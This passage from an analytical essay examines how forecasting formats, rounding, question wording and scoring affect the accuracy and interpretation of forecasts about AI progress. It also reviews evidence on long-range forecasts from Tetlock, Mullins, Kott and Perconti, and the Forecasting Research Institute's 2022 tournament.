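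The rounding test understates the loss from using words instead of numbers, because it assumes that readers know which number a phrase stands for. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. Their report to President Kennedy described this as "a fair chance of success", and Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

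The study's main limitation for AI strategy is that people made their forecasts, on average, only 76 days before the question closed. Friedman and colleagues found similar results for shorter and longer horizons within the data, but they warn that the data can't show how precision relates to accuracy several years ahead. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) explain that the tournaments were meant to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgments, which required questions that would be settled quickly. The tournaments weren't designed to measure the risk of rare disasters.

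Any advice about rounding at longer horizons is therefore inference. Rounding adds the same expected error at every horizon, while forecasters' own errors probably grow. If a person's probabilities for 2045 are typically 20 points away from the best anyone could give, those errors add 0.04 to the expected Brier score. Rounding to the nearest ten points adds about 0.0008, one fiftieth as much. Writing 62% does no harm, but it isn't worth spending time choosing between 62% and 64%.

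Yearly rates are an exception, because small differences compound. Rounding a yearly chance of 1.4% down to 1% lowers the implied chance over 25 years from 30% to 22%. Anyone who plans to extend a yearly rate over decades should keep the decimal.

### Measuring precision with noise

Rounding forecasts is an awkward way to measure their precision when there are few of them, because it can improve a score by luck. Rounding 76% up to 80% improves the score whenever the event happens. Such gains largely cancel out over thousands of forecasts but not over 30. Very coarse rounding also pushes all forecasts towards 50%, which improves the score of anyone who does worse than chance.

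An alternative is to add random noise to the forecasts and see how much it takes to make the score noticeably worse. The analyst converts each probability into log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A computer adds a small random amount to each, converts the results back into probabilities and scores them. It repeats this many times to get an average score, then increases the noise. If a lot of noise barely changes a forecaster's score, the last digits of their probabilities added little to their accuracy.

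Log-odds are better than percentage points for deciding how finely to state a probability, because a two-point increase hardly matters at 50% but triples a probability of 1%. Doubling the odds is the same step in log-odds at any starting probability, and it moves 50% to 67%, 1% to about 2%, and 99% to about 99.5%.

On the logarithmic score, any amount of this kind of noise worsens the average result, even for sloppy forecasts, because a step in the wrong direction always worsens the score more than an equal step in the right direction improves it. The score steadily worsens as the noise increases, so the analyst has to choose how much worse counts as noticeable, and the result depends on that choice. It is safest to compare two sets of forecasts using the same cut-off, for example to see whether a prediction market's prices are more precise than individual answers. In the Good Judgment Project's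 data, the market's prices were slightly more precise.

The method needs many settled forecasts, so nobody can yet use it to find out how precise AI forecasts for 2045 are.

### Ranges that are too narrow

The median participant in Yaniv and Foster's trivia experiment needed ranges 17 times as wide as the ones they gave. If the errors had followed a bell curve, a factor of about three and a half would have been enough, so some answers must have been very far off. Forecasts of AI progress probably have large misses too, because growth multiplies errors. A forecaster with an 80% range should therefore think hardest about its ends, for instance by asking what would have to happen for the answer to be ten times higher.

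A group's ranges can show overconfidence before anyone knows the answer. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, asked readers of his website to give 90% ranges for future developments in AI, and their ranges differed so much that no outcome could fall inside most of them. Suppose 100 readers forecast the best score on a benchmark two years ahead. Some expect progress to stall and say 30% to 45%, while others expect a breakthrough and say 70% to 95%. If no score falls inside more than 50 of the ranges, at least 50 readers will be wrong whatever happens.

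A calibrated group might all miss on one question, but over many questions about 90% of their ranges should contain the answer. That is impossible if the ranges usually overlap so little that no answer could fall within more than about half of them. This test can't detect errors that the whole group shares, because a group that agrees on one narrow range will pass even if the range is far from the truth.

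AI experts' ranges have sometimes held up well. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers and found that their 90% ranges had missed only once, when AI failed to beat humans at the video game Angry Birds before the range ended. But if an event hasn't happened and its range still has 15 years left, nobody can yet say that the range missed.

### Asking for values or for probabilities

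*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of asking people to forecast an uncertain quantity, using 1,147 participants recruited online. One quantity was the dollar's value in Russian roubles on 31 May 2024. In the fixed-value format, people divided 100% probability among five ranges: below 80, 80 to 85, 85 to 90, 90 to 95, and 95 or more. In the fixed-probability format, they gave five values, one each for a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance that the answer would be that value or lower.

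The fixed-probability format was better at identifying good forecasters. The correlation between a person's accuracy in the first survey and the last was 0.58, compared with 0.26 for the fixed-value format. Accuracy in the three surveys in between explained 66% of the variation in accuracy in the first and last surveys, compared with 17% for the fixed-value format.

Their simulations suggest why. When the outcome fell in the range most people expected, the fixed-value scores were so close together that good forecasters barely stood out. When it fell in a surprising range, only a poor forecaster who had made an extreme forecast could get a perfect score. The full study, which used 36 questions, also found the fixed-probability answers more consistent.

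Consistency doesn't prove that the average fixed-probability answer is closer to the truth. The format also confused some people, who gave values that went down as the probabilities went up. A form that rejects answers in the wrong order would catch this mistake.

### How the listed answers change the forecast

The wording of a question can change its answer even when the event stays the same. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge descriptions of events instead of the events themselves. Each description has a level of support, s, which is the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is:

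P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Listing the parts of an event separately usually brings more evidence to mind, so people tend to give the parts a higher total probability than the event as a whole. In one experiment, students estimated that 58% of deaths in the United States were from natural causes. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 73%.

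People will probably give a lower estimate if asked about "a catastrophe caused by AI" than if the question lists cyberattacks, engineered viruses, loss of control and other causes, although both versions cover the same events. It is hard to know which wording is better, because a short description may lead people to overlook real dangers, while a long list may make them overestimate each one.

Adding detail to an outcome should lower its probability, but it can raise the probability people give it. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Of those asked how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, 47% said 10% or more. Of those asked how likely this was to happen because humans couldn't control advanced AI, 51% did. Loss of control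 is only one way for AI to cause such an outcome, so it can't be the more likely of the two. The four-point gap may be due to chance, but it is in the direction support theory predicts.

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) found in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* that when people assign probabilities to a list of categories, they seem to start by giving each one the same probability and then adjust too little. People who knew more about the subject did this less, but even leading experts in decision analysis did it somewhat.

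Suppose someone believes there is a 10% chance that AI will reach a milestone before 2030, a 30% chance that it will do so in the 2030s and a 60% chance that it will take longer. Suppose also that their survey answers fall 60% of the way from an equal split across the categories to what they believe. If the survey offers those three categories, an equal split gives each 33%, and the person will say 19% for before 2030. If the survey instead lists 2027, 2028 and 2029 separately, an equal split gives each of the five categories 20%, and the person's answers for the three early years will add up to 30%, three times what they believe.

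This bias probably matters more for distant forecasts, because people know less about what will happen that far ahead. Surveys can reduce it by giving different people different categories and checking whether the answers change.

### A chance by a given year, or a year for a given chance

The two formats also exist for dates. A survey can ask "What is the chance that this will happen by 2040?" or "By what year is there a 50% chance that this will have happened?" If we plot the probability a person gives to the event having happened by each year, the first answer is the height of the curve at a given year, and the second is the year when the curve reaches a given height. A consistent person's answers to both questions would lie on the same curve.

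AI researchers as a group gave different forecasts depending on how the question was asked. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The other half gave the years at which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The date with a 50% probability was 34 years away for the first group and 17 years away for the second. If the yearly chance were steady, it would be 2% for the first group and 4% for the second.

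The fixed-year format also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. When Grace and colleagues combined the formats, the 2023 even-odds date was 2047, 13 years earlier than in 2022. This large change, which followed the release of ChatGPT, was still smaller than the gap between the formats. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) write that they gave both formats equal weight because they don't know which is more accurate.

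Nobody has established why the answers differ. One plausible reason is that asking for the year with a 90% chance assumes that the event will almost certainly happen. Someone who thinks there is a 25% chance that it never will has no true answer to give. That person could easily answer a fixed-year question with a probability of 75% or less. But a fixed-year question, such as whether machines could outperform everyone within ten years, may make people start from "probably not" and adjust too little.

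Unclear instructions can blur the distinction further. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, also split respondents between the two formats. Its fixed-date instructions define 0% as certainty that something isn't the case or "will never occur". That would confuse someone who is sure that an event won't happen by 2030 but thinks it may happen by 2060.

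The fixed-year format can also miss the even-odds date. When that date falls after the last year listed, analysts have to estimate it by fitting a curve. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible curve with a long tail, to each person's three answers, and reported an even-odds date of 2116, 93 years ahead, for the automation of all occupations. The fixed-year group usually gave no probability for anything beyond 50 years, so its contribution to that date depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

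### All tasks or all occupations

The 2116 date is surprising because the survey defines full automation of labour much as it defines machines that can do every task. The first means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than humans, and the second means the same for every task. An occupation is mostly a collection of tasks, yet the even-odds dates were 69 years apart. The gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the researchers surveyed in 2016 gave full automation of labour an even chance within 122 years.

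Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. Only the question about tasks told people to assume science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, people answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Support theory would suggest that these earlier questions made the obstacles easier to imagine. People may also have considered whether employers would adopt the machines, even though the question asked them not to.

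The two versions can't both be good forecasts of the same event. Anyone who quotes only 2047 or only 2116 leaves out that the researchers' answer depended on how the question was worded. An AI strategy that depends on the difference needs a question that defines the work more concretely, for example by giving a fixed list of jobs and the cost of doing them.

### Checking one format against another

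A newer survey avoids the problem of events that may never happen by asking two questions. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts and superforecasters for the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. It then asked what date they would expect if this did happen. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at most of the tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

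The median expert gave the event an 80% chance of happening. Assuming it happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. If we treat these medians as one person's beliefs, the overall chance by 2050 is 80% × 50%, or 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until about 2057. Quoting 2050 without the 80% therefore puts the date of even odds about seven years too early.

Asking for both a level and a date can also show whether people's answers are consistent. The same panel forecast METR's task length at 80% success, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, a doubling about every 7 months. At that rate, task length would reach 8 hours around September 2027, but the median expert said 2030. The public's median forecasts were 3 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours in 2037, but the growth rate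 implied by the first would reach 8 hours by the end of 2027. Superforecasters' answers were much more consistent, at 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours in 2028.

The experts may have expected progress to slow sharply in 2027, or they may have answered each question without comparing it with the other. Researchers could find out by showing people what their first answer implies and asking whether they want to change either answer.

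### Very small probabilities

The answer format matters most for tiny probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5% for any cause and 2% for AI. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked for the chance in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning. The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, and estimates of a lesser catastrophe also fell sharply. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post that mainly criticises a different question, notes that the extinction answers differ by a factor of 750,000.

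Almost any policy decision would depend on whether the risk of extinction is 5% or 1 in 15 million. With eight billion people alive, a measure that cut the risk by one hundredth of its value would save four million lives on average if the risk were 5%, and about five if it were 1 in 15 million.

Neither number is very reliable. People asked for a percentage tend to give whole numbers, and for many of them 1% or 5% may just mean "unlikely but possible". But 1 in 15 million by 2100 is less than one in a billion per year. Mammal species typically last roughly a million years, so this would make humanity about a thousand times safer than most of them, despite nuclear weapons and AI. The examples may have led people to choose a number that seemed suitably rare compared with a lightning strike. The follow-up changed the units and added the examples at the same time, so the results don't show how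 much each contributed.

Experts and superforecasters may be less easily swayed. A member of the institute's staff, commenting under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, thought that the effect was probably smaller for both groups, because most experts had already thought about these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The staff member was making a reasonable guess, not reporting a test. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Whole percentages can't express the superforecasters' answer, since 0% would mean that extinction is impossible and 1% would be more than two and a half times their estimate.

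The format of a probability also affects how worrying it seems. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) summarises experiments in which people found a "5% chance" less worrying than "1 in 20", and "1 in 20" less worrying than "10 in 200". It suggests giving a risk in more than one format, and notes that frequencies may work better than percentages for risks below 1%.

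Scoring does little to correct very small probabilities of human extinction from AI. If extinction doesn't happen, the Brier scores for 0.1% and 0.001% differ by about one millionth. The logarithmic score would separate them clearly if it did happen, but nobody would be alive to calculate it. A more practical test is to ask people, in the same format, about several rare events whose frequencies are known and measure how far off their answers are. Their answers about AI could then be read with that error in mind.

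### Which format loses least

For horizons of up to about a year, the evidence supports asking for the probability that a clearly defined event will happen by a fixed date, in whole percentages, with decimals below about 2%. A very similar format worked in the Good Judgment Project, but the use of decimals is an inference from how much accuracy superforecasters lost when researchers rounded their extreme answers. For quantities, Zhu and colleagues' results favour asking for the values at several fixed probabilities, at least when the aim is to find good forecasters.

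No experiment has compared the formats at horizons of ten years or more, so the choice at those horizons rests on reasoning. An even-odds date on its own is a poor format because nobody can score it properly. A forecast of a 50% chance by 2047 will get a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event has happened by then. Dates with a 10% chance are more useful because they can be checked earlier. If a forecaster gives such dates for 30 unrelated milestones, about three should have happened by their dates if the forecaster is well calibrated. The fixed-year format can include a near year so that it can be checked early too.

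Since the two date formats gave such different answers, a long-range survey should use both, each with different respondents, and publish the results separately before combining them. It should first ask whether the event will ever happen, as the Forecasting Research Institute did.

How precisely to state a date depends on how quickly the probability is changing. In the institute's survey, the chance of artificial general intelligence rises by about 1.3 percentage points a year between 2050 and 2065, after allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive before 2100. Rounding a date in that period to the nearest five years changes the probability by at most about three points, which adds only 0.001 to the expected Brier score. If a milestone's probability rises from 10% to 90% within two years, it increases by more than three points a month. Rounding that date to the nearest year could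 change the probability by 20 points, so the month is worth stating.

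## What checked forecasts over five to thirty years show

Nobody has tested answer formats at long horizons, but researchers have checked some old forecasts whose dates have passed. Published success rates for forecasts more than ten years ahead range from 14% to 89%. Much of that spread comes from how researchers scored the forecasts.

For years the best-known finding came from Philip Tetlock, who wrote in a 2015 book with Dan Gardner that the accuracy of political experts in his research had fallen toward chance five years out. The underlying scores show a smaller decline. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) compared Tetlock's results for one or two years ahead with those for mostly three to five years. At the longer horizon, the experts' discrimination was about a fifth lower and their calibration slightly worse.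 Non-experts lost less than a tenth of their discrimination, and their calibration improved.

### Nuclear weapons and national borders

Tetlock's project also included a few questions with horizons of 10 and 25 years, the last of which came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024). In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and back this with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters did the same for a slightly different list and also judged 40 possible border changes, through secession, force or negotiation.

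Specialists were people who had worked or written on the subject. The 1988 group had 4 specialists on nuclear weapons, and the 1997 group had 11, along with 9 specialists on borders. Tetlock and colleagues compared everyone with two simple rules. One always predicted no change, and the other gave every case the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance. The table shows the Brier scores.

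| Topic and horizon | Share that happened | Base-rate rule | No-change rule | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
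| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

After 25 years, the nuclear specialists' forecasts still had about half the error of the base-rate rule. On borders, forecasters had roughly a third less error than that rule at 10 years but only about a tenth less at 25, and specialists did no better than anyone else.

Both groups were well calibrated, but the nuclear specialists had an advantage because their discrimination was twice that of the non-specialists. Pakistan's 1998 tests were the only nuclear event within five years of a forecast. In 1997, specialists had given Pakistan an average chance of 58%, and non-specialists 38%. At 25 years, specialists gave an average of 72% to the nuclear events that happened and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for non-specialists. For borders, the figures were 37% and 14% for specialists, and 41% and 14% for non-specialists.

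Tetlock and colleagues suggest that scientists understand how to build a bomb better than they understand what causes borders to change. They think four questions might reproduce most of the specialists' judgments about a country: whether it has an active weapons programme, whether it thinks its survival is at stake, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether sanctions, strikes or aid could persuade it to stop. One participant wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. The forecast named the countries and a rough period, and giving an exact year would have been much riskier.

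The researchers stress that the evidence is thin. They deliberately chose slow-moving subjects, and forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. The five nuclear events in the 25-year data involve three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea each count twice. Forecasters answered in steps of ten percentage points, so they couldn't express the difference between 1% and 4%, and 65% of all answers were zero. The study shows that some people can roughly sort cases over 25 years, but it can't show whether finer probabilities would have been useful.

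Forecasters also adjusted too little for the horizon. If the risk is steady, someone who gives an event a 20% chance over 5 years should give it 67% over 25. Most people who gave 10% or more over 5 years gave a lower 25-year figure than this calculation implies, though the nuclear specialists came closest. Averaging several people's forecasts reduced errors, especially at 25 years.

Tetlock and colleagues extend the error curves and estimate that border forecasts would become as bad as always saying 50% after a little over 50 years, while nuclear specialists would still do better than that after 100. Always saying 50% is a weak benchmark. Its error score is 0.25, while always predicting no nuclear change scored 0.12 at 25 years. Each curve is also based on only three horizons.

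### Scoring the forecasts against other histories

These scores could have changed if a few events had gone differently, so Tetlock and colleagues scored the same probabilities against invented outcomes. The forecasters had not answered questions about what would follow if events went that way.

The researchers and the colleagues they consulted found only one alternative to what happened at least moderately plausible, which was that Iran acquired nuclear weapons between 2008 and 2022. In that case, the nuclear specialists' lead over the others would have grown slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had acquired nuclear weapons too, everyone's scores would have been much worse, but the specialists would still have led by 0.36.

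The 1997 forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The specialists put it at 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, and the others at 13% and 18%. Since nobody used one, the specialists had a Brier score of 0.01 across the two horizons and the others 0.06. If a nuclear war had begun by 2007, the scores would have been 0.85 and 0.73, and the specialists would have lost their lead. The two groups gave almost the same probabilities for 50 and 100 years, so their records can't help anyone choose between them.

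A forecaster can earn a good record on catastrophes through knowledge, or by giving low probabilities in a period when none occurs. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the harsher logarithmic score to discourage forecasters from dismissing such risks, but even that score can't separate luck from knowledge if the event hasn't happened.

### Technology, population and the economy

Open Philanthropy also commissioned *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which collected 769 forecasts with horizons of at least ten years from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. They covered subjects such as space technology, energy and population. Researchers could check 435 of them.

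A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of the forecast year, so a 10-year forecast could miss by 3 years and a 30-year forecast by 9. By this rule, 152 forecasts, or 35%, succeeded. The success rate hardly changed with the horizon, but the wider margins at longer horizons make lucky guesses more common. Mullins calculated how often a random guess would succeed if the event were equally likely in any of 59 years.

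| Horizon | Forecasts checked | Successes | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 128 | 33% | 13–22% |
| More than 20 years | 260 | 36% | 23–38% |

The 10-year forecasts did nearly three times as well as random guessing. Those over 20 years did only a little better than guessing on average, and those at the longest horizons did about the same. If this model of guessing is fair, skill fell as the horizon lengthened, even though the success rate stayed steady. Muehlhauser doesn't find the model convincing, partly because many of the forecasts were not about the date of an event.

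Mullins's test doesn't support the conclusion that every forecasting method beat guessing. It could only show whether a method was significantly worse than guessing, and Mullins counted every method that passed as better. Expert panels' forecasts passed with a success rate of 17%, below the 21% expected from guessing overall. Forecasts that extended numerical trends did best, with 48% of all those checked succeeding. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report by the research organisation RAND, so the gap may reflect that report as much as the method. Economic forecasts succeeded 18% of the time and population forecasts 41%.

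An earlier study by the same group covered only technology and used the same 30% margin. It found that 38–39% of forecasts up to 10 years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer-range ones. In Mullins's newer collection, 37% of technology forecasts succeeded, so the results depend heavily on which documents are chosen.

### One set of forecasts, four success rates

A US Army Research Laboratory study, *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), reached a far more optimistic result. Kott and Perconti took 81 statements about 2020 from works written in the 1990s, including a novel. Ten senior army scientists each scored statements on subjects they knew, using a scale from 0 (not true at all) through 0.5 (half true) to 1 (entirely true), with steps in between. A technology counted as available if any developed country had a working,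 tested system, even if no army had used it in battle.

Kott and Perconti reported several success rates, and their data allow a stricter one.

| Way of counting | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Statements judged more than half true | 73% |
| Average credit | 76% |
| Statements judged at least half true | 81% |
| Statements that pointed to a promising area of research | 89% |

The highest figure includes systems that nobody had yet built, as long as research on them was active and had advanced. It is useful for choosing research programmes, but not for knowing which weapons an enemy will have.

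The army scientists also used an easier test than Mullins did. Suppose someone in 1996 forecast a technology for 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would give full credit, because the technology existed by 2020. Under Mullins's rule, it would have to appear between about 2013 and 2027, so the forecast would fail.

Both studies ignored how sure the forecasters were. Kott and Perconti turned "it is possible, if research goes well" into a plain statement that the technology would be available, which may have made the forecasters look worse. Kott and Perconti also left out statements that were too vague, such as the "growing role of information", and didn't count important technologies that the forecasters failed to mention. A military planner would care about those missed technologies at least as much as about false alarms.

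Forecasts were more accurate for information technologies than for weapons and vehicles. The average credit was 0.87 for sensing, computing, communications and command systems, and 0.65 for systems with physical effects. Albright (2002) found a similar gap in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000, with about 80% correct for computers and communications and less than about 50% correct for every other field. Albright's explanation is that computing already had steady trends of rising capability and falling cost in 1967, which forecasters could extend.

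### Why most old forecasts can't be judged

Muehlhauser concluded that we can learn very little from old forecasts about how accurate long-range forecasting is. Many were too vague to judge. A 1964 report forecast that "a central data storage facility with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. This came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. A 1977 forecast that US cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 was clear enough to check.

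Even clearly worded forecasts can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. Mullins's team found two sources to check it against, but one counted people aged 15 and over, and the two figures differed substantially. Other forecasts were about Yugoslavia or the Soviet Union, which no longer existed by the forecast date.

Almost no forecasters stated a probability, so their calibration can't be checked. The difficulty of their forecasts was usually unknown too, and a forecaster can build a good record from easy predictions, such as that the world's population will stay above five billion. Muehlhauser would like to compare old forecasts with a simple method, such as extending the trend, but the information needed has rarely survived. Hardly anyone planned to check the forecasts, so forecasters had little reason to aim for accuracy.

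### Did exact forecasts do worse?

Exact forecasts rule out more outcomes, so they should fail more often than loose ones. The old collections can't show how much more often, because the researchers had no pairs of exact and loose forecasts by the same people about the same events.

Mullins's data allow a rough comparison between forecasts' success rates and the researchers' ratings of how much interpretation each forecast needed before they could judge it. Across the 12 documents with at least ten checked forecasts, documents whose forecasts needed more interpretation tended to have higher success rates, with a correlation of about 0.6. Without one NASA document, *Outlook for Space*, the correlation is about 0.05. In that document, 79% of the forecasts needed moderate interpretation, and the success rate was 68%. It also extended numerical trends, the most successful method, so the looseness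 of its forecasts may not explain their success.

Some exact forecasts failed only because of the marking rule. Notes that Open Philanthropy published with Muehlhauser's review describe a 1978 forecast that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close. But Mullins treated the forecast as a claim about when the figure would reach 55.2%. It had reached 55% in 1985, just outside the permitted margin, so the forecast failed. The researchers labelled it "mostly realized", but this didn't affect the success rate. Marking by date is especially strict for quantities that change slowly.

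Another forecast, from 1975, described the antennas that NASA's deep-space stations would have in 1985. The description was correct, but it had already been true in 1972, so Mullins recorded a 13-year error. Under the same rule, forecasts that something would not happen, such as one that fusion power would not become a significant source of energy by 2000, often received an error of zero years, though they may have been easy to get right.

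A wider margin makes a forecast more likely to succeed, even if the forecaster knows nothing. By Mullins's calculation, a random guess would succeed 1.6% of the time if it had to hit the exact year, 21% with the 30% margin, and 60% if the event could come at any time up to twice the forecast horizon. A success rate therefore means little without knowing the margin allowed. Researchers could distinguish poor foresight from strict scoring by scoring each old forecast at several margins and comparing it with a trend or a random guess at each one. Future forecasters can make this easier by giving a probability and a range, and by wording each forecast so that it can be clearly judged right or wrong.

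### Why longer questions can look easier

Websites where volunteers forecast public events have thousands of settled questions, so they seem a better place to study horizons. On both Metaculus and PredictionBook, earlier forecasts on a given question tend to be worse. But on PredictionBook, forecasts on longer-running questions scored at least as well as those on short ones, and on Metaculus the relationship between a question's length and its scores depends on the method of analysis.

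People often choose one-week questions about something in real doubt, such as a close vote, while their five-year questions are more often about dramatic events that rarely happen. If the vote has a 40% chance of passing, a forecaster who knows this exactly has an expected Brier score of 0.24, where lower is better. If a country has a 3% chance of leaving the United Nations within five years, a perfect forecast has an expected score of 0.03. Even an uninformed forecaster who says 10% will score 0.01 if the country stays. The forecaster's score on that question improves as the deadline approaches and the probability falls toward zero. Yet someone comparing the two questions would wrongly conclude that people forecast better five years ahead than one week ahead.

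One remedy is to subtract each question's average score from the score of every forecast made on it. Earlier forecasts then do slightly worse on both Metaculus and PredictionBook. Grouping the forecasts by horizon before calculating a correlation can make a weak pattern look strong, because averaging removes most of the variation. With individual forecasts, the correlation between horizon and Brier score is only about 0.02 on Metaculus and about −0.02 on PredictionBook. The Metaculus data are also limited because the roughly 45,000 data points come from only 557 questions, and each point is a snapshot of the crowd's median, which changes little from one snapshot to the next.

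Settled questions can also mislead, because those settled before their deadline are mostly ones where the event happened. A ten-year question written in 2020 would usually still be open in 2026 if its event hadn't happened. Analysts who want to know how often such events happen should wait until a whole set of questions reaches its deadline.

In the Good Judgment Project, according to notes from Open Philanthropy, ordinary participants were about as good as chance at telling which events would happen roughly 375 days before a question closed. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and they were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Their accuracy might also fall only slowly over several years, but these data don't reach that far.

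### What a small sample can show

Even a clean set of long-range forecasts is usually small. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to each of 50 unrelated events. If that probability is right, about 5 events should happen. The standard error of the observed share is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 50), or about 4 percentage points. A true rate of 5% is little more than one standard error away, so 50 forecasts can't reliably distinguish it from 10%. The table shows how often each result would occur.

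| Events that happen out of 50 | If the true chance is 10% | If the true chance is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or fewer | 11% | 54% |
| 3 or 4 | 32% | 36% |
| 5 or more | 57% | 10% |

Three or four events would tell an analyst almost nothing, because that result is about as likely if the true chance is 5% as if it is 10%. Even at a true chance of 5%, at least five events would happen one time in ten, which would make the 10% forecasts look sound. An analyst would need about 240 questions to detect the difference four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level.

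Forecasts of rare events are even harder to check. If none of the 50 events happens, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 6%, which would produce that result about one time in twenty. A forecaster who gave each event 0.1% and one who gave each 3% could both claim success.

Small samples can reveal large errors. If someone gives 50 events an 80% chance and only half of them happen, the gap is more than five standard errors. Even 18 forecasts can be informative. In a study that Kott and Perconti cite, 13 of 18 forecasts from 1981 about mental health care proved correct after 30 years. Someone flipping a coin would get at least 13 right about 5% of the time.

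These calculations assume the events are independent. Even a correlation of 0.1 between each pair of the 50 outcomes would raise the standard error from 4 points to about 10. The answers to questions about AI will often be correlated, because a general speed-up or a pause would change many of them at once.

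## How AI forecasts have fared, as single questions and as detailed scenarios

Many AI forecasts from the past five years can now be checked, and most of their errors were in the same direction. Most of these forecasts answered separate questions, each with its own date and measurable outcome. Others were part of scenarios, which combine dozens of claims into a connected story about several years.

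### The 2022 tournament

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute put 172 questions to 169 superforecasters and domain experts (specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease). The extinction estimates of 0.38% and 3% came from this tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had settled, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. These included three about AI benchmarks and one about when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

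| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' average was two and a half times as high, but they too had thought each outcome less likely than not.

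The same people, who had underestimated progress in AI, overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Overall, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

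Individual members of both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that always predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

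The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose views on long-term risk to trust. It found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of the various risks by 2100, so the results don't help resolve the gap between 0.38% and 3%. The test was weak, though, because 38 questions with horizons of about three years contain few surprises that could distinguish the two groups.

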